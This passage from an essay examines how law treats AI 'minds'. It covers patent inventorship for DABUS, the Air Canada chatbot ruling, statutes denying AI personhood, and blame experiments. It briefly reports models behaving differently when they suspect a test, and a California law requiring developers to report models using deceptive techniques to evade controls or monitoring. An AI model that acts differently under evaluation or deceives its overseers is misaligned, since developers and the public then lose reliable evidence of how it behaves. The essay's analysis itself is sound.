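American patent law attributes mental states to companies selectively. A company can know about a patent and be liable for encouraging others to infringe it, but it can't conceive an invention, even though its employees do so on its behalf. Law & Crime reports that Stark saw no inconsistency in this. Under copyright law, however, an employer is "considered the author" of what its employees write. Thaler tried to use this rule by calling the Creativity Machine his employee. Millett answered that the rule only passes on rights in a work that a human created.

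Courts might have used attribution for DABUS in two ways, and neither would have been easy. They could have treated Thaler's thoughts as the machine's, as they treat a manager's thoughts as a company's. But DABUS isn't a legal person, and by his own account Thaler did not conceive the container. Or they could have treated the machine's idea as Thaler's. That would have solved the problem of legal personhood, since Thaler is a person, but judges would have had to accept that a machine's internal state can be an idea, which is the question they were avoiding.

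Another difference, according to Mukherjee and Chang, is that rational people govern companies, while nobody governs an AI system in the same way. This is a good reason not to apply the company rules to AI unchanged, but it is weaker when a user sets the agent's goal, reads its log and can switch it off.

### Taking away the excuse

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. When he sought the money, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defence and ordered the airline to pay.

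California has since barred a version of this argument by statute. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The section took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Baker Botts.

Suppose the drinks company's agent makes the bottle's wall too thin, and a bottle shatters and cuts a customer. The company can't defend itself by saying that the agent thinned the wall on its own initiative. It can still argue that the bottle didn't cause the cut, or that nobody could have foreseen the problem. The second argument could restore much of the old defence, because a lawyer could call the agent's behaviour unforeseeable instead of autonomous. How much the statute changes therefore depends on how strictly judges treat that argument, but either way nobody has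 to decide what the agent knew or wanted.

A New Jersey bill would go further by classing chatbots as consumer products and making providers liable for injuries even if they took all reasonable care (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Neither the machine's state of mind nor the provider's would affect liability. Lawmakers introduced the bill on 5 October 2026, and it was still in committee in mid-November.

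Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel is proposing a law to confirm that AI is not a person and cannot shield anybody from criminal liability (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Under existing criminal law, someone who has a courier deliver a poisoned cake is as guilty as if she had delivered it herself, because the courier didn't know about the poison. The same reasoning applies to someone who deliberately uses an AI agent to commit a crime, as long as the law treats the agent as having no guilty mind. If a court credited the agent with its own intentions, a defence lawyer could argue that the agent chose to commit the crime.

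Lawmakers who want to hold people responsible for what AI does have a practical reason not to ascribe mental states to it. This approach works less well when nobody intended or expected the harm, because prosecutors would then have to show that a person was reckless or negligent in releasing the AI agent.

### Laws about what machines are

Several American states have passed or are considering laws that deny legal personhood to AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) lists laws passed in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Oklahoma's House passed such a bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and in late June similar bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri.

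Idaho's law denies personhood to AI in the same sentence as nonhuman animals, features of the environment and inanimate objects. The legislators presumably didn't think that dogs have no minds, so the law isn't evidence of whether they thought machines have them. Cody Maynard, who filed the Oklahoma bill, talked mainly about rights. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* quotes him as saying that AI is a man-made tool and should have no more rights than a hammer.

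According to Strohacker's (2025) *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, the Ohio bill would declare AI systems nonsentient. They could not marry, own property, run a business or bear liability, and their users would be liable instead. Under the Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746*, state law would not consider an AI system to possess "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings".

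A legislature's vote determines how state law treats machines, not whether they are conscious. The Regulatory Review contrasts these laws with Anthropic's description of its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain". It also objects that they permanently close the question of personhood, but a later legislature can repeal an ordinary statute. A better objection is that the declarations are unnecessary, since Ohio could bar AI systems from owning property and make their users liable without taking a position on sentience, as Idaho and California show.

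Hoel and Aguirre (2026) make a more careful case against AI personhood in *The Rights Monster*. They argue that the architecture of current neural networks makes them unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, their consciousness would be the wrong sort for personhood, partly because the most advanced systems work in swarms. The second argument is meant to hold even though new evidence could undermine the first. Company-style personhood is a separate matter because companies can sign contracts without being conscious. That debate has to be about consequences, such as whether people would keep control.

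### Whom people blame

Ordinary people are less reluctant than judges to attribute a guilty mind to a machine. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Markus Kneer and Michael Stuart gave 347 people a story in which an AI system risks poisoning people by using a new fertiliser. The more sophisticated the system in the story, the more willing participants were to say it knew about the risk. Those who thought it knew also blamed it more. The results suggested that participants shifted some of this blame from the system's human user.

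In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), a follow-up by the same two researchers, 513 participants read about a human, a group such as a company, or a robot that knowingly risked serious harm. Participants judged all three similarly on how wrong the action was and whether the agent had been reckless. When given the option to say that the robot "knew" about the risk only figuratively, they generally declined.

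Participants, however, blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't, although people usually judge humans more harshly after a bad outcome. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody has been hurt, people sense that blaming the robot would let a human escape responsibility. This explanation of participants' motives is a guess, but it fits what legislators are doing in California.

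It isn't clear that people blame machines because they think machines have minds. In two studies with more than 3,000 participants, Gabriel Lima and colleagues (2021) found that people wanted to punish automated agents even though they didn't attribute mental states to them or expect the punishment to achieve anything. Other studies may have found otherwise because of the stories they gave participants. A story in which a robot weighs up a known risk makes the robot sound like a thinker before participants answer any questions.

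Newer work has mostly confirmed that people can shift blame from humans to machines. Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants in all three countries were fairly willing to hold the weapon morally responsible and partly excused the humans involved. Mengchen Dong and Konrad Bocian (2024) found that people did this in a self-serving way, assigning responsibility to AI for their own wrongdoing but not for other people's.

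The participants in these experiments responded to short stories, while jurors hear days of evidence and get instructions from a judge. Still, the experiments give California a good reason for its rule, because some jurors would probably go easier on the company that deployed a clever machine if a lawyer could tell them the machine acted alone.

The opposite danger is that a person near the machine takes the blame for something she could hardly have prevented. Mukherjee and Chang use the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An employee who has to approve a hundred of an agent's orders every hour is in that position. A rule that a human must always be responsible doesn't ensure that the right person is held responsible.

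### When a developer reports that its model suspected a test

AI developers regularly describe their models in mental terms. Anthropic's September 2025 safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes a transcript with the model's response to its tester, "I think you're testing me", and in later reports developers have discussed how often their models suspect a test. This matters in practice because if a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

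A developer's report that its model suspects it is being tested would be weak evidence in court that the model has a mind. Researchers usually count a model as suspecting a test when its output mentions the possibility or its internal activity shows a certain pattern, and neither criterion requires them to claim anything more about its mind. But the report could be strong evidence of what the developer knew. American rules of evidence generally allow a plaintiff to use a company's own statements against it, and a company that has published a warning that its model acts differently under test will struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen a difference.

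California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, also from 2025, puts this vocabulary into law. It requires developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents to the state, including a model's use of "deceptive techniques" against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deceiving someone ordinarily involves intending to mislead them, but the Act does not specify whether a model must have any intent. The drafters were more cautious in defining catastrophic risk. The definition covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, so officials can compare what a model did to a crime without finding that it had a guilty mind.

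### A prediction that could fail

Institutions may use mental-state language for AI where it assigns risk to humans, but refuse it where it would give AI rights. To test this, two lawyers working separately could collect every statute and appeal ruling from 2027 to 2031, in a few chosen countries, that depends on what an AI system knew, intended or conceived. For each one, they would record whether the lawmakers or judges themselves ascribed such a state to the machine, and who would gain or lose by it. The prediction fails if lawmakers and judges ascribe mental states to AI no more often where this puts a burden on people than where it would create a right. A legislature or highest court giving an AI system a right because of what the system thinks or feels would also be strong evidence against the prediction.

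The part about rights has held up well so far, but it has to include rights that people seek through a machine, because neither DABUS nor the Creativity Machine would have owned anything if Thaler had won. Beach's ruling in Australia would have made DABUS an inventor without finding that it had any mental state, so it isn't really a counterexample. The best counterexample is outside the courts. In August 2025 Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations, partly in case the models have a welfare to protect, and it now signs some mathematics papers with Claude's name. The company made these choices voluntarily and can reverse them, but they give a machine protection or credit because of what it might feel or think.

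Most of these examples don't support the part about risk. In *Quoine*, the judges denied that the program had a mind and looked at the programmer's to decide who bore a loss worth thousands of bitcoin. California's rule on autonomy and New Jersey's bill put risk on companies without mentioning mental states, and Ohio would put it on users while declaring that machines have no mental states. Only the law on reporting deception clearly fits the claim.

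The evidence fits a narrower prediction better. Lawmakers will describe machines as deceiving or evading when they want developers to watch for and report dangerous behaviour, because those words identify the behaviour most easily. When somebody has to pay damages or go to prison, lawmakers and courts will treat the machine as a tool, because attributing a mind to it would give the defendant somebody else to blame. This prediction is based on only a few examples, so testing it requires new cases. Several judgments that made companies pay because their AI "knew" of a danger would count against it.

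In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the law professor Lawrence Solum imagined an AI system that manages a trust fund, and considered the objection that it couldn't really believe or intend anything. Solum thought that experience should settle the matter. Nobody would credit an AI with knowledge if its behaviour were no more impressive than a thermostat's. But if people dealt every day with AI systems that showed all the signs of complex beliefs and intentions, they might abandon the presumption that such systems don't really have them, especially if scientists found that the processes behind the behaviour were like those in a human mind.

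People now use such systems every day, and the experiments on blame suggest that many already hold the presumption only weakly. Lawmakers have so far responded by writing the presumption into legislation. Maynard explained his Oklahoma bill partly by citing stories of people trying to marry AI companions and confusion over whether these systems are sentient.

The history of companies gives Solum's argument more support, because the law attributed criminal intent to them long before it attributed religious beliefs to them. In the eighteenth century William Blackstone wrote that a corporation could not commit a felony. In 1909 the US Supreme Court upheld a railroad's criminal conviction by counting its employees' intentions as the company's own, and the religious rights in *Hobby Lobby* came a century later. The law may not develop the same way for AI systems, because a company has money to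 pay a fine and owners who want its rights protected. Under a bill like Ohio's, an AI system could not own anything, so it would have no money to pay a fine.
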